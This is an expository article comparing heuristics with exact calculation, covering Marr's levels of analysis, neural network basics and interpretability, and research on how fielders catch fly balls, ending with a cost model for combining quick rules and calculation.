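# Learned heuristics and exact calculation in intelligent agents and neural networks

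## What counts as a heuristic and what counts as an exact calculation

People, animals and machines can often solve the same problem by two different kinds of method. The standard illustration is a baseball outfielder trying to catch a fly ball. The outfielder could estimate the ball's speed, launch angle and spin and the direction of the wind, solve the equations of motion, and run to the spot where the ball will land. The outfielder could also watch the ball and run so that it keeps rising steadily in view. Gigerenzer and Gray (2017), in *A Simple Heuristic Successfully Used by Humans, Animals, and Machines*, describe an even simpler rule for a ball that is already high in the air: the player looks at the ball and adjusts their running speed to keep the angle of gaze constant. A player who follows this rule reaches the landing point without calculating where it is.

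A heuristic is a simple rule that uses few cues and gives a good enough answer in the cases where it is used. An exact algorithm gives the correct answer for every input in a stated range. Column addition with carrying, as taught in school, is an exact algorithm for whole numbers of any length.

*Heuristics, History of* (Hertwig and Pachur, 2015) traces the word "heuristic" to attempts to avoid exhaustive search. In the thirteenth century, the Catalan philosopher Raimundus Lullus built a device of six concentric discs that generated every combination of certain religious and philosophical attributes. With nine attributes on each disc, there are 531,441 combinations, and methods of this kind soon become impractical as problems grow. Mathematicians, and later artificial intelligence researchers, therefore wanted rules that find a reasonable solution by examining only some of the possibilities.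 Biologists and psychologists adopted the word to describe how animals and people actually decide. Psychologists usually define a heuristic as an efficient process, conscious or unconscious, that ignores part of the information, as in *Heuristic decision making* (Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier, 2011).

A heuristic is not second-best by definition, although many psychologists came to see it that way after the 1970s, when Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky ran experiments that linked heuristics to errors of reasoning. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue against that view using a rule for guessing, for example, which of two cities is larger. The rule goes through the available cues in order of reliability (does the city have a major-league soccer team?), stops at the first cue on which the cities differ, and ignores the rest. Averaged over 20 studies, it predicted new cases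 more accurately than multiple regression, which weighs all the cues, and it looked up an average of 2.4 cues where regression used 7.7. But regression is not an exact algorithm for comparing city sizes, and no procedure that works from such cues could be. A heuristic can therefore be more accurate than a more complicated method, but it can at best match an exact algorithm on the problems that algorithm covers.

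Exactness is a relation between a procedure's input and its output, so an exact calculation can still give a wrong answer if the input is wrong or the formula doesn't suit the situation. Without air resistance, a ball that leaves the bat at speed *v* and angle *θ* lands at a distance of *v*² sin(2*θ*)/*g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 30 metres per second and 45 degrees, that distance is about 92 metres. A fielder who misjudged the speed as 29 metres per second but calculated without error would get about 86 metres and stand about six metres from where the ball lands. Even with the right speed, the formula may be inaccurate for a real ball because it ignores air resistance.

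### Three questions in one contrast

The distinction between heuristic and exact methods involves three questions, and a method can count as exact on one and heuristic on another. Are its answers always correct, or only approximately correct? Does it apply one rule to all inputs, or many narrow rules that together cover them? Does it use a model of the thing it deals with, or react to cues?

A commuter might estimate the length of a drive by starting from thirty minutes, adding ten if it is raining and fifteen on a Friday evening, and subtracting five during the school holidays. Researchers who study neural networks call this kind of method a "bag of heuristics", meaning many narrow rules, each covering some inputs, whose outputs add up to an answer. A weather service instead predicts with a world model, an internal representation of the state and laws of the thing being predicted. Its computers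 start from a description of the current atmosphere and apply physical laws to simulate it hour by hour, though the resulting forecast is still only approximate.

A multiplication table shows that whether a method is exact and whether it is a patchwork are separate questions. A child who has memorised every product up to 12 × 12 has an exact method for that range, since all 144 answers are right. The method is also an extreme patchwork, because each pair of numbers has its own entry and nothing connects 7 × 8 with 7 × 9. It has no entry for 13 × 14.

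| Method | Always correct? | One rule or many? | Uses a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised table up to 12 × 12 | Yes, within the table | Many | No |
| Telling even numbers by their last digit | Yes, for all whole numbers | One | No |
| Turning Celsius into Fahrenheit by doubling and adding 30 | No | One | No |
| The commuter's adjustments | No | Many | No |
| Simulating the weather | No | One set of laws | Yes |
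| Replaying a written list of chess moves on a board | Yes | One set of rules | Yes |

A method can use few cues and still be exact. The last-digit test ignores nearly all of a long number and is never wrong. An approximate rule can also give exactly the right answer for some inputs. The temperature rule converts 10 degrees Celsius to 50 degrees Fahrenheit, which is correct, but it converts 30 to 90 when the true figure is 86. Someone who checked it only at temperatures near 10 degrees Celsius could mistake it for the exact formula.

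The line between one rule and many is also not always sharp. Long multiplication is a single procedure for numbers of any size, but a person doing it looks up the product of each pair of digits in a memorised table. Whether that counts as one rule or a hundred small facts depends on the level of detail at which one describes it, and cognitive scientists have a fairly standard way of specifying that level.

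### Behaving as if one had solved an equation

In *The Selfish Gene*, Richard Dawkins wrote that a person who catches a ball behaves "as if" he had solved a set of differential equations, and that at some subconscious level "something functionally equivalent to the mathematical calculations is going on". Gigerenzer and Brighton quote this passage and read the "as if" as a sign that Dawkins was not quite sure whether brains perform the calculations. They reply that there is no evidence that brains do.

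The problem is that "functionally equivalent" has a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, the fielder ends up where a solution of the equations would have sent him. This is true of everyone who catches the ball, by whatever method, so it doesn't help us identify the method. On the strong reading, something in the fielder's brain represents the ball's speed and angle and combines them as the equations do. A successful catch is poor evidence for this claim about the intermediate steps.

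The neuroscientist David Marr drew the distinction more finely. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) argued that fully understanding any information-processing device requires explanations at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register. The top level is what the device computes and why. A cash register adds because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, paying for two piles separately should come to the same total, and returning an item should cancel its price. On Marr's account, these conditions define addition. The middle level is the procedure and the way the device represents numbers. The bottom level is the hardware. A child with a pencil may well follow the same procedure as an electronic cash register, adding from right to left and carrying, even though the hardware is very different.

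The way a number is represented affects which operations on it are easy. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. As Marr points out, it is easy to see whether an Arabic numeral is a power of 10 but not whether it is a power of 2, while the reverse is true in binary. Roman numerals make multiplication difficult. A neural network might represent a number in a form that few people would think of, such as a position on a circle, and a procedure that looks bizarre on paper could be natural in that form.

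In this scheme, "as if" statements belong to the top level. So does the question of whether a method is always correct, which one can in principle settle by comparing its answers with the right ones. Whether the method is a patchwork or uses a world model are questions about the procedure. Correct answers are weak evidence about the procedure, because different procedures can produce the same ones. Mistakes are more informative. Someone who adds 47 and 38 and gets 75 has probably forgotten to carry, while someone who gets 90 has probably rounded both numbers up. Marr similarly argued that different vision algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways when an experimenter pushes them to their limits or withholds information they need. He and Tomaso Poggio gave up their first algorithm for how the brain matches the images from the two eyes mainly because of experiments on human perception,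 but they kept their theory of what the brain had to compute.

Researchers have since applied the three levels to artificial networks. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) illustrates them with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects. One claim is that the model completes sentences grammatically. A second is that it finds the subject, works out whether it is singular or plural, and then picks the verb to match. A third is that a particular set of neurons encodes the subject's number. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the first could be true even if the second is false.

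### The parts of a neural network

A neural network is, in effect, a very long arithmetic expression with adjustable numbers in it. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the total, often one that replaces negative totals with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. If a neuron of this kind has weights 2 and −1, the inputs 3 and 4 give 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2, so its activation is 2. The inputs 1 and 4 give a total of −2, so its activation is zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Large networks have billions of weights, which is why their builders do not understand how they work, as Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) observe in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*.

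Most language models are transformers, networks that process text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and keep a list of numbers for each token. Two kinds of block take turns updating these lists. An attention block moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes how much weight to give each earlier token, then mixes in information from them in those proportions. For example, the next word after "The keys to the cabinet" should be "are", because "keys" is plural, even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. An attention block can copy the information that the subject is plural from "keys" to the end of the unfinished sentence. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block uses ordinary layers of neurons to update each token's list separately. In this example, it might use the information that the subject is plural and a verb is due next to raise the score of "are".

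A single pass is one run of the network from input to output, with no written intermediate steps. A language model that writes out its working makes a new pass for every token, and each pass can use the text so far.

A network learns its weights through training, which starts from more or less random values and a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. For every weight, gradient descent computes whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. Suppose a network has a single weight *w* and outputs *w* times its input, and the right answer for the input 3 is 12. With *w* = 2, the output is 6 and the squared error is 36. The slope of the loss with respect to *w* is 2 × (6 − 12) × 3 = −36, so increasing *w* lowers the loss. A step of one hundredth of the slope's size raises *w* to 2.36, which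 raises the output to 7.08 and lowers the loss to about 24. Training repeats this over many examples.

Language models are trained mainly to predict the next token. Ku and colleagues note that this objective is one thing about the models that people understand well, since people wrote it down. In Marr's terms, that is knowledge of the top level only. The loss depends on outputs, so weights that amount to a lookup table have the same loss as weights that amount to a formula if both give the same outputs on the training examples.

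To find out whether a network has done more than memorise, researchers hold back some examples as a test set. Hertwig and Pachur describe the same precaution when heuristics are compared with regression. Test examples usually come from the same source as the training examples, so a harder check is an out-of-distribution input, one unlike those the network was trained on. For a network trained on sums of two-digit numbers, 52 + 17 is an ordinary test question even if that sum is new to it, but 5,217 + 3,846 is out of distribution. A set of rules fitted to two-digit sums may well fail on the longer sum, while school addition would still work. Even if the network failed, its method might still be exact for two-digit numbers, as the child's multiplication table is exact up to 12 × 12.

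Researchers can also look inside a network. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's inner computations that aims to translate them into algorithms people can understand. Often the goal is to find a circuit, the subset of the network's parts that produces its behaviour on one task. Single neurons can be a poor guide to these computations because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

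A linear probe is a linear model fitted to a network's activations to test whether particular information can be read from them. For example, to test whether a layer encodes if a sentence's subject is singular or plural, a researcher runs a thousand sentences through the network, records the layer's activations, fits the probe on some of the sentences, and tests it on the rest. If the probe does well, the information is present at that layer, though the network may not use it.

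A causal intervention tests a hypothesis about what part of a network does. The researcher changes or removes an internal activation and checks whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. In activation patching, the common version, the researcher first runs the network on "The keys to the cabinet" and stores its activations. The researcher then runs it on "The key to the cabinet", for which the next word should be "is", and runs this singular phrase again with one activation replaced by its stored counterpart from the plural phrase. If the output changes from "is" to "are", that part of the network seems to carry the number of the subject. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka add that some researchers doubt whether such a change is enough to establish what the part does without intervention.

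## How people catch a thrown ball

*Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* lists what a fielder needs to know to predict where a ball will land: the ball's size and mass, its initial direction, speed and angle, and local constants such as drag, air density and gravity. According to the theory of trajectory prediction, which the article credits to Saxberg, fielders perceive the initial values and feed them into an internal simulation of the ball's motion, which would be a world model. They then run to the predicted landing point and wait there.

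A ball's flight is harder to calculate in air than in a vacuum. Air resistance acts against the ball's motion and grows roughly with the square of its speed. If the ball is spinning, the Magnus force also pushes it at right angles to both its direction of travel and the axis of its spin. Wind alters both forces. McBeath, Nathan and colleagues (2008), in *Paradoxical pop-ups*, compute realistic flights by advancing the ball in small steps of time and recalculating the forces at each step.

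Air resistance considerably reduces how far a ball travels. In an experiment in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball* (McLeod and Dienes, 1996), a ball launched by a machine at 24 metres per second and 64 degrees landed 36 metres away. Without air resistance, it would have travelled about 46 metres. McLeod and Dienes also cite Brancazio's estimate that air resistance can reduce the distance of a well-hit baseball by up to 40%.

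Fielders have little time to collect this information. McLeod and Dienes consider three balls launched at 45 degrees towards a fielder 45 metres away, at about 22, 24 and 26 metres per second. The slowest lands five metres in front of the fielder and the fastest five metres behind. After 840 milliseconds their paths have barely separated, yet fielders in the experiments had set off in the right direction by then on 74% of catches. Either people estimate the speed of a distant ball very accurately, or they can tell which way to run without knowing where the ball will land.

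### Chapman's result

In 1968 Seville Chapman showed that the second option is possible. His derivation ignores air resistance and is simplest with heights measured from the fielder's eye level. Suppose the ball has horizontal speed *u* and starts with vertical speed *w*. After *t* seconds its height is *wt* − *gt*²/2. It returns to eye level after *T* = 2*w*/*g* seconds, so its height can also be written as *gt*(*T* − *t*)/2.

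Now suppose the fielder is standing at the landing point. The ball has *T* − *t* seconds left to travel, so its horizontal distance from the fielder is *u*(*T* − *t*). The elevation angle, *α*, is the angle between the horizontal and the fielder's line of sight to the ball, and its tangent is the height divided by the horizontal distance:

tan *α* = [*gt*(*T* − *t*)/2] / [*u*(*T* − *t*)] = *gt*/(2*u*)

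The time remaining, *T* − *t*, cancels out, so the tangent grows in direct proportion to the time since launch. From anywhere else along the ball's line of flight, the distance is not *u*(*T* − *t*), so the time remaining does not cancel and the tangent's growth speeds up or slows down.

If *u* and *w* are both 20 metres per second and *g* is rounded to 10, the ball stays up for four seconds and lands 80 metres away. Its height is 15, 20 and 15 metres at one, two and three seconds. For three people standing still in line with the flight, the tangents of the ball's angle of elevation would be as follows.

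| Where the fielder stands | At 1 s | At 2 s | At 3 s | Growth of the tangent | Correct move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the landing point (80 m) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | Steady | Stay |
| 10 m too deep (90 m) | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Slowing | Run in |
| 10 m too close (70 m) | 0.30 | 0.67 | 1.50 | Speeding up | Run back |

The tangent of the elevation angle is the height, in metres above eye level, at which the ball would appear on an upright pane of glass one metre in front of the fielder's eye. For a fielder at the landing point, this height increases by 25 centimetres every second. The angle itself grows unevenly, reaching about 14, 27 and 37 degrees at the three times.

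Chapman's result also covers a running fielder. If the fielder who starts 10 metres too deep runs in at a constant 2.5 metres per second, they reach the landing point when the ball does. The horizontal gap between fielder and ball closes at 22.5 metres per second instead of 20, so the tangent is *gt*/(2 × 22.5), which is 0.22, 0.44 and 0.67 after one, two and three seconds. It still grows steadily, but more slowly.

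### Turning the result into a rule for running

As McLeod and Dienes point out, this does not yet help anyone catch a ball. The fielder would already have to know where and when the ball will land to choose 2.5 metres per second. Real balls also do not follow parabolas.

They showed that the fielder does not need to find any special speed. Let *y* be the ball's height above eye level and *x* its horizontal distance from the fielder, so that *x* = *y*/tan *α*. If the fielder starts running while the ball is rising in view, and keeps the tangent growing at whatever steady rate it has, the tangent will be positive and finite at the end. When the ball drops to eye level, *y* is zero, so *x* must also be zero, which means the ball has reached the fielder. The argument assumes nothing about the shape of the flight, so it holds with drag, but the fielder must be able to run fast enough to keep the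 growth steady.

Researchers call this method optical acceleration cancellation. The fielder runs so that the tangent of the ball's elevation angle grows at a constant rate. A fielder running in speeds up when the growth slows and slows down when it accelerates. A fielder running back does the reverse. McLeod and Dienes add that, for a person standing still, slowing growth almost always means that the ball will land in front of them, and accelerating growth that it will go overhead, whatever the air resistance. That could explain how fielders choose a direction so early, and how children might discover the rule from balls thrown towards them.

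The gaze heuristic described earlier, which keeps the angle itself constant, is simpler but suits fewer cases. In the example, the fielder who is 10 metres too deep sees a tangent of 0.21 after one second. To keep it at 0.21 while the ball climbs, they would have to be 43 metres further back one second later, even though the ball will land in front of them. Even at the top of the flight, when the ball is briefly not rising, they would have to back away as fast as the ball approaches to keep the angle fixed. The gaze heuristic works better once a ball is falling steeply. McLeod and Dienes considered another simple rule, in which the angle grows at a constant rate. Under this rule the angle can pass 90 degrees, which puts the ball behind the fielder's head. A fielder who keeps the tangent growing steadily never reaches 90 degrees, because the tangent becomes infinite there.

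McLeod and Dienes filmed six skilled ball players, mostly cricketers, running to catch balls from a bowling machine 45 metres away. The machine varied its speed at random, so balls landed up to about 10 metres in front of or behind the fielder. The researchers measured the fielder's position every 120 milliseconds and calculated the ball's position, and they used these to work out the angle of gaze throughout the run.

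The running speeds followed no common pattern. Fielders accelerated all the way over long distances, but over short ones they accelerated and then slowed down. The acceleration of the tangent, however, stayed close to zero in nearly every run. When McLeod and Dienes fitted a straight line to it for 42 successful catches, they found a reliable departure from zero in only three.

The fielders also kept moving until the moment of the catch, unless they had only a metre or two to cover. In a second experiment, the researchers aimed the machine higher, so that the ball landed in much the same place but stayed in the air for about four seconds instead of three. The fielder ran more slowly and again arrived at the same time as the ball, although he could have used the extra second to get there early and wait if he had known the landing point. This fits optical acceleration cancellation, which brings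 the fielder to the right place without his needing to know in advance where it is. McLeod and Dienes acknowledge that fielders might know where the ball will land but not use that knowledge as they run.

Those calculations leave out the runner's limits. In *Catching fly balls*, Kistemaker, Faber and Beek (2009) simulated a runner who follows the rule with a delay between seeing and moving. Kistemaker, quoted in 80 Percent Mental's *Catching Fly Balls Is A Lot Like Rocket Science*, described the simulated paths as largely consistent with real ones. The paths differed at the start, where real fielders tend to step forward first, even when they then run back.

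### Balls hit to one side

Optical acceleration cancellation controls movement towards and away from the ball. For balls hit to the left or right, Chapman suggested adding a constant-bearing rule, in which the fielder runs so that the compass direction to the ball does not change. If that direction stays fixed while the distance shrinks, the fielder and the ball must meet. A later version, generalised optical acceleration cancellation, controls the tangent and also uses what the fielder sees to correct the bearing. If the ball drifts to one side of where it should appear, the fielder speeds up or slows down.

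McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser proposed a rival explanation, the linear optical trajectory, in 1995. They thought it implausible that a fielder would control the vertical and horizontal angles separately. They proposed instead that the fielder runs so that the ball's image travels in a straight line. For example, if the image on the imaginary pane of glass is 10 centimetres to the side when it has risen 30 centimetres, it should be 20 centimetres to the side when it has risen 60. The rule fixes the direction of the image's path but not the image's speed.

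These theories are hard to tell apart by watching people catch balls, because they all predict successful catches along similar running paths. So in *Catching fly balls in virtual reality*, Fink, Foo and Warren (2009) changed the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight. In the set-up Brown University (2010) describes, eight varsity baseball players and four varsity softball players wore head-mounted displays and ran freely in a 40-foot-square space to catch computer-generated balls, some of which followed physically impossible paths. The researchers recorded the positions of each player's head and glove.

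Impossible flights are useful because the two theories can predict different movements for them, as a made-up case shows. Suppose the ball in the earlier example reaches its peak after two seconds and then descends at a steady 10 metres per second instead of accelerating. It still lands 80 metres away after four seconds, so a fielder who has correctly worked out the landing point and is standing there has no reason to move. But the tangent, which rose until the peak, stays at 0.50 for the rest of the flight. A fielder who keeps the tangent growing steadily would have to run about seven metres in and then return.

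For a ball hit to one side, the same change in vertical motion also distinguishes optical acceleration cancellation from the linear optical trajectory. A fielder who follows the linear rule must keep the image's vertical and sideways movement in proportion, so a disturbance in one requires an adjustment that accounts for the other. A fielder who cancels optical acceleration can correct for the vertical disturbance by running forwards or backwards.

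Fink and colleagues found that the players' movements matched the predictions of optical acceleration cancellation and were inconsistent with both trajectory prediction and the linear optical trajectory. This is stronger evidence than the filmed catches because the researchers changed what the fielders saw, and the fielders' running changed to match. It counts most clearly against the idea that fielders calculate the landing point once, early in the flight, and then run to it. A fielder who kept recalculating would also change course after a disturbance.

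### High pop-ups

Fielders' mistakes also give clues to their method. A pop-up is a ball hit almost straight up that comes down in or near the infield. Professional players find very high pop-ups surprisingly difficult. They wander forwards and backwards underneath them, and sometimes lunge at the last moment.

McBeath and colleagues trace the problem to backspin. A bat that strikes well below the centre of the ball sends it up steeply with a lot of spin, and the Magnus force then acts mainly horizontally. This force pushes the ball back towards the batter as it rises and outwards as it falls. On an ordinary fly ball, drag outweighs this effect, and horizontal speed falls smoothly. On a steep pop-up, the Magnus force is much stronger than drag, so the ball can stop moving horizontally near the top and then speed up again. With still more spin, the ball loops, drifting backwards for a while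 before moving outwards again.

They simulated what a fielder who cancels optical acceleration would do with three such balls. The bat met each ball a little further off centre than the last:

- With an offset of 1.5 inches, the ball lands just beyond the fielder, who goes back almost to the right place, then runs in, then has to go back again.
- At 1.6 inches, the ball nearly stops moving horizontally at its peak and lands close to where the fielder started. The fielder runs in too far and lurches backwards in the final second.
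- An offset of 1.7 inches produces a complete loop, and the ball lands about 30 feet from home plate. A fielder who starts 100 feet away has a fairly smooth run in and slightly overshoots, so this most bizarre flight is not the hardest to deal with.

Former major league infielders told McBeath and colleagues that pop-ups landing 100 to 130 feet from home plate are usually the most difficult, which agrees with the simulations. The rule still works in principle on these flights, because the proof that a steadily growing tangent leads the fielder to the ball also applies to loops, provided the fielder can run fast enough. But while the rule normally takes a fielder along a short, smooth path, here it requires sudden reversals very late, and the ball may drop before the fielder can complete them.

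Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2015) cite the pop-up work as confirmation that fielders follow the rule even when the ball's flight is far from parabolic. That seems too strong, since the 2008 paper compared simulated paths with what players commonly do and remember, not with filmed runs. The wandering could also occur if fielders predicted the landing point but assumed a roughly parabolic flight. They would go to the wrong place and have to correct the mistake as the ball came down. McBeath and colleagues themselves suggest that players learn their technique on low balls, whose paths are close to parabolas.

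### What the rule leaves out

Fielders often give up on a ball well before it lands, and optical acceleration cancellation does not explain how they know it is out of reach. In *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) asked six people with long experience of ball sports to catch tennis balls from a machine and to call "no" as soon as they realised they could not reach one. Each participant faced 96 balls, some impossible to catch.

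A fielder using optical acceleration cancellation could judge a ball uncatchable only if they are already running at full speed and the tangent of the ball's elevation angle is still speeding up or slowing down. At any lower speed, they might still be able to correct the error. The amount of optical acceleration does not show how much correction is needed, because it contains no information about distance. A ball one metre up and one metre away appears at the same angle as one ten metres up and ten metres away.

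On average, the participants called "no" 1.42 seconds into the flight, while running at 46% of their top speed. Some were standing still. They had exceeded 90% of their top speed before the call in only two of 218 cases, so they must have used some other information to judge what they could reach. Postma and colleagues did not establish what that information was, and assumed that the calls were accurate enough. The result doesn't rule out that people steer by optical acceleration cancellation once they have decided to go for the ball.

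Some catches also seem to require prediction because the fielder looks away. In the 1954 World Series, Willie Mays of the New York Giants turned his back on a ball hit deep into centre field, ran straight towards the fence and caught the ball over his shoulder. *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* (Postma, den Otter and Zaal, 2014) describes the view of Chodosh and colleagues that good fielders generally look at the ball, predict where it will land, run there at full speed and wait. The filmed cricketers did not do this, and Postma and colleagues report that fielders in experiments keep their eyes on the ball even when it flies over their heads. Brown University's account notes that fielders rarely turn their backs, which is why the Mays catch is famous, and suggests that he may also have been lucky. But if skilled players can do this even occasionally, they must be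 able to keep running towards a place without watching the ball continuously.

Reaction time becomes a problem when the ball is very fast. A person needs about a fifth of a second to react to what they see. This delay hardly matters over a three-second fly ball, but if a ball arrives in 0.4 seconds, half its flight is over before the first reaction can begin. *Predictive and Reactive Control During Interception* (2026) argues that people cannot rely on feedback alone because of such delays, and that prediction alone is also inadequate when the target may change course. Cricket batters seem to combine the two. According to *Predictive and prospective control strategies of elite batters during interception tasks* (2026), they move their eyes ahead to where they expect the ball to bounce, then adjust using what they see after the bounce.

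However, *The earlier you know, the smoother you act* (2026) cites research that explains even fast table tennis shots by a continuous link between movement and visual cues, with no explicit prediction.

### A test with altered gravity

*The predictive outfielder* (Aguado and López-Moliner, 2025) is the most direct recent challenge to optical acceleration cancellation. It proposes that fielders do predict where the ball will land, using visual cues and two familiar constants, the ball's size and the strength of gravity, and that they update the prediction as they run.

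A few steps are enough to calculate when and where a ball will land. A football 22 centimetres wide that fills 0.0055 radians of the visual field must be 0.22/0.0055 = 40 metres away. If its elevation angle starts to increase at 0.43 radians per second, its vertical speed is about 40 × 0.43 = 17.2 metres per second. It will return to eye level after 2 × 17.2/9.81, or about 3.5 seconds. Similar steps give the landing position. If gravity were 10% stronger, a fielder who assumed the normal value would overestimate the flight time by 10% and run based on that estimate. Optical acceleration cancellation doesn't use the ball's width or the strength of gravity.

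Aguado and López-Moliner tested this in virtual reality with 12 participants, excluding one for poor eye-tracking data. They made gravity normal, 10% weaker or 10% stronger, and varied the ball's size in the same way. Each participant completed 900 trials, with the ball landing three metres from the starting position. Under stronger gravity, people took more curved paths to balls that landed in front of them and less curved paths to balls that landed behind. The predictive model reproduced this pattern, but a simulated fielder using generalised optical acceleration cancellation did not, even with extra adjustable parameters. Ball size had little effect on the running paths.

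The model fitted best with a weight of 19% on the Earth's gravity and 81% on the gravity in the simulation. So if participants were predicting, they had largely adapted to the new conditions, which, according to the model, the visual cues allowed. The task may also have encouraged prediction. The ball disappeared for the last tenth of its flight, and participants had to head for where they thought it would land and press a button when they thought it was back at eye level. They didn't catch anything or receive feedback, and the simulation had no air resistance.

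Aguado and López-Moliner say that their model and generalised optical acceleration cancellation are almost indistinguishable under normal gravity, so they see no conflict with Fink's results. If they are right, fielders use visual information throughout the flight, and the open question is whether they turn it into an estimate of a time and a place or use it to adjust their running directly.

### Catching as optimal control

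In *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies* (2016), Belousov, Neumann and colleagues approached the disagreement by asking how someone with human limitations could best catch a ball, rather than starting with a rule or a theory of the fielder's brain. They then checked whether the answer resembled the known heuristics.

Their simulated catcher has a position and velocity on the ground and a direction of gaze. At each moment it chooses how hard and in which direction to push, and how fast to turn its gaze. The researchers set its top speed from data on the sprinter Usain Bolt and made it slower when running backwards. Random disturbances affect the ball's flight. Each observation of the ball's position contains an error, which is smallest when the catcher looks straight at the ball and grows as the ball moves towards the edge of its view.

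The catcher therefore works with a belief, made up of a best estimate of the situation and a measure of its uncertainty. Between observations, the catcher uses an internal model of the ball's flight to project the estimate forward in time, and the uncertainty grows. Each observation corrects the estimate and reduces the uncertainty. Mathematicians call this type of problem, in which an agent must act on incomplete observations of a changing situation, a partially observable Markov decision process.

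To decide what to do, the catcher looks for the sequence of future actions with the lowest total cost:

cost = (final distance from the ball)² + final uncertainty + uncertainty along the way + effort

Each term in the cost function has a weight, and effort grows with the square of the force the catcher applies. The catcher carries out only the first action in the sequence, then looks at the ball again and recalculates the whole plan. No term includes the tangent of an angle, a constant bearing or a straight line.

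Belousov and colleagues first gave their simulated catcher a task that earlier researchers had set human fielders: a ball that flew 15 metres in three seconds and landed about six metres from the catcher's starting position. The catcher kept its eyes on the ball and ran a slightly curved path, as people do. The tangent of the ball's elevation angle grew steadily, and its bearing stayed constant to within about five degrees. The ball's vertical and sideways angles also stayed in the proportion that the linear optical trajectory heuristic requires. All four heuristics in the literature described the simulated run about as accurately as they described human runs.

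They come out as optimal solutions partly because a long-range forecast is little better than a guess when the flight is unpredictable, so the runner does better to keep watching and correcting. Sprinting and then waiting also takes more effort than running at an even pace and arriving with the ball. Chapman had already shown that someone who runs this way will see the tangent grow steadily. The steady tangent may therefore be a by-product of running efficiently rather than the runner's goal.

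The researchers then made the ball fly over the catcher's head, too far to reach by running backwards. The best plan was now to turn away from the ball, sprint, and turn back to follow it near the end. While the catcher faced away, its uncertainty grew and it relied on its internal model to steer. None of the four heuristics described this run, even in its final stage, when the catcher was watching the ball again.

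Finally, they varied two ratios for this difficult ball. The first is the randomness of the ball's flight relative to the error in the catcher's observations. The second is the catcher's reaction time divided by the duration of the flight, which is about 0.07 for an outfielder with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a three-second fly ball.

| | Short reaction time relative to the flight | Long reaction time relative to the flight |
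|---|---|---|
| **Flight predictable relative to observation error** | Turns to the ball as soon as possible and follows it to the end | Runs to the predicted point without checking |
| **Flight unpredictable relative to observation error** | Switches several times between running and looking | Misses the ball |

When catchers could reach the ball without turning away, they ran purely reactively if its flight was unpredictable and their reaction time was short. Belousov and colleagues say that a baseball outfielder can track the ball throughout its flight. They suggest that the catcher behind home plate, who has a fraction of a second to move a glove, may rely entirely on prediction.

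This account explains why a tracking rule would be useful, but it does not show that people find the rule by optimisation. The simulated catcher moves as if it were following simple heuristics, but it performs a very elaborate calculation. A person could produce the same run by following a simple rule that evolution or practice had tuned. The researchers place their explanation at the computational level, the highest of Marr's three levels. Aguado and López-Moliner note that the model also represents positions in metres and does not explain how a fielder would obtain them from what the eye sees.

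Reviewers for NIPS, the conference where the paper appeared, raised similar doubts in their published reports. One asked why a reactive fielder could not also turn and run. A further simple rule might be enough, such as starting to run forwards whenever some angle related to the ball changes too quickly. Another thought the paper's main problem was its lack of human data, since nobody had compared the simulated turn-and-sprint runs with real ones.

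Such a rule could start the sprint, but a fielder facing the other way can't see the ball, so the rule would also have to specify which way to run and when to look back. If the direction and timing came from a fixed habit, the fielder would still be using a heuristic, but if they varied correctly with the speed and height of each ball, they would amount to a rough prediction of its flight. Researchers could test which is the case by hiding the ball from fielders as they turn and measuring how closely their runs match its path.

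## Why one agent keeps both quick rules and slow calculation

A fielder who tracks most balls but turns and runs to a predicted spot for a few uses two methods for one job. Whether that makes sense depends on how often each method works and how much time and effort it takes.

Suppose an agent answers a long series of questions. A quick rule runs on every question and gives the right answer 90% of the time. The agent can accept that answer, or spend two more seconds on a calculation that gives the right answer 99.9% of the time. The procedure is exact, but the agent sometimes makes a mistake carrying it out. A right answer is worth *V*, a wrong one is worth nothing, and each second is worth *c*, because the agent could have spent it on something else.

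Calculating raises the chance of a right answer by 0.099 but takes two seconds longer. If a right answer is worth *V* and a second of the agent's time is worth *c*, always calculating is better than always using the quick rule only when 0.099*V* is more than 2*c*, or when *V*/*c* is more than about 20. If a right answer is worth only ten seconds of the agent's time, the agent does better by always using the quick rule than by always calculating.

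But 90% is an average, and the quick rule will be more reliable on some questions than on others. If the rule has probability *p* of being right on a question, calculating instead gains (0.999 − *p*)*V*. At *V*/*c* = 10, this exceeds 2*c* when *p* is below about 80%, so the agent should still calculate on those questions if it can recognise them.

If four-fifths of the questions are easy, and the quick rule gets 98% of the easy ones and 58% of the hard ones right, its average is still 90%. With *V* = 10 and *c* = 1, four policies compare as follows.

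| Policy | Right answers | Extra seconds per question | Value per question, less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never calculate | 90.0% | 0 | 9.00 |
| Always calculate | 99.9% | 2 | 7.99 |
| Calculate on a random fifth | 92.0% | 0.4 | 8.80 |
| Calculate on the hard fifth | 98.4% | 0.4 | 9.44 |

The last two policies spend the same time calculating, but one is worse than never calculating and the other is the best of the four. The best policy needs a signal that separates hard questions from easy ones. If producing that signal took more than 0.44 seconds per question, the agent would do better without it. Ignoring the time needed to produce the signal, using both methods is best when *V*/*c* is between about 5 and 105. Below that range, calculation isn't worth the time even on hard questions, and above it, calculation is worth the time on easy ones too.

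### The best program for a limited machine

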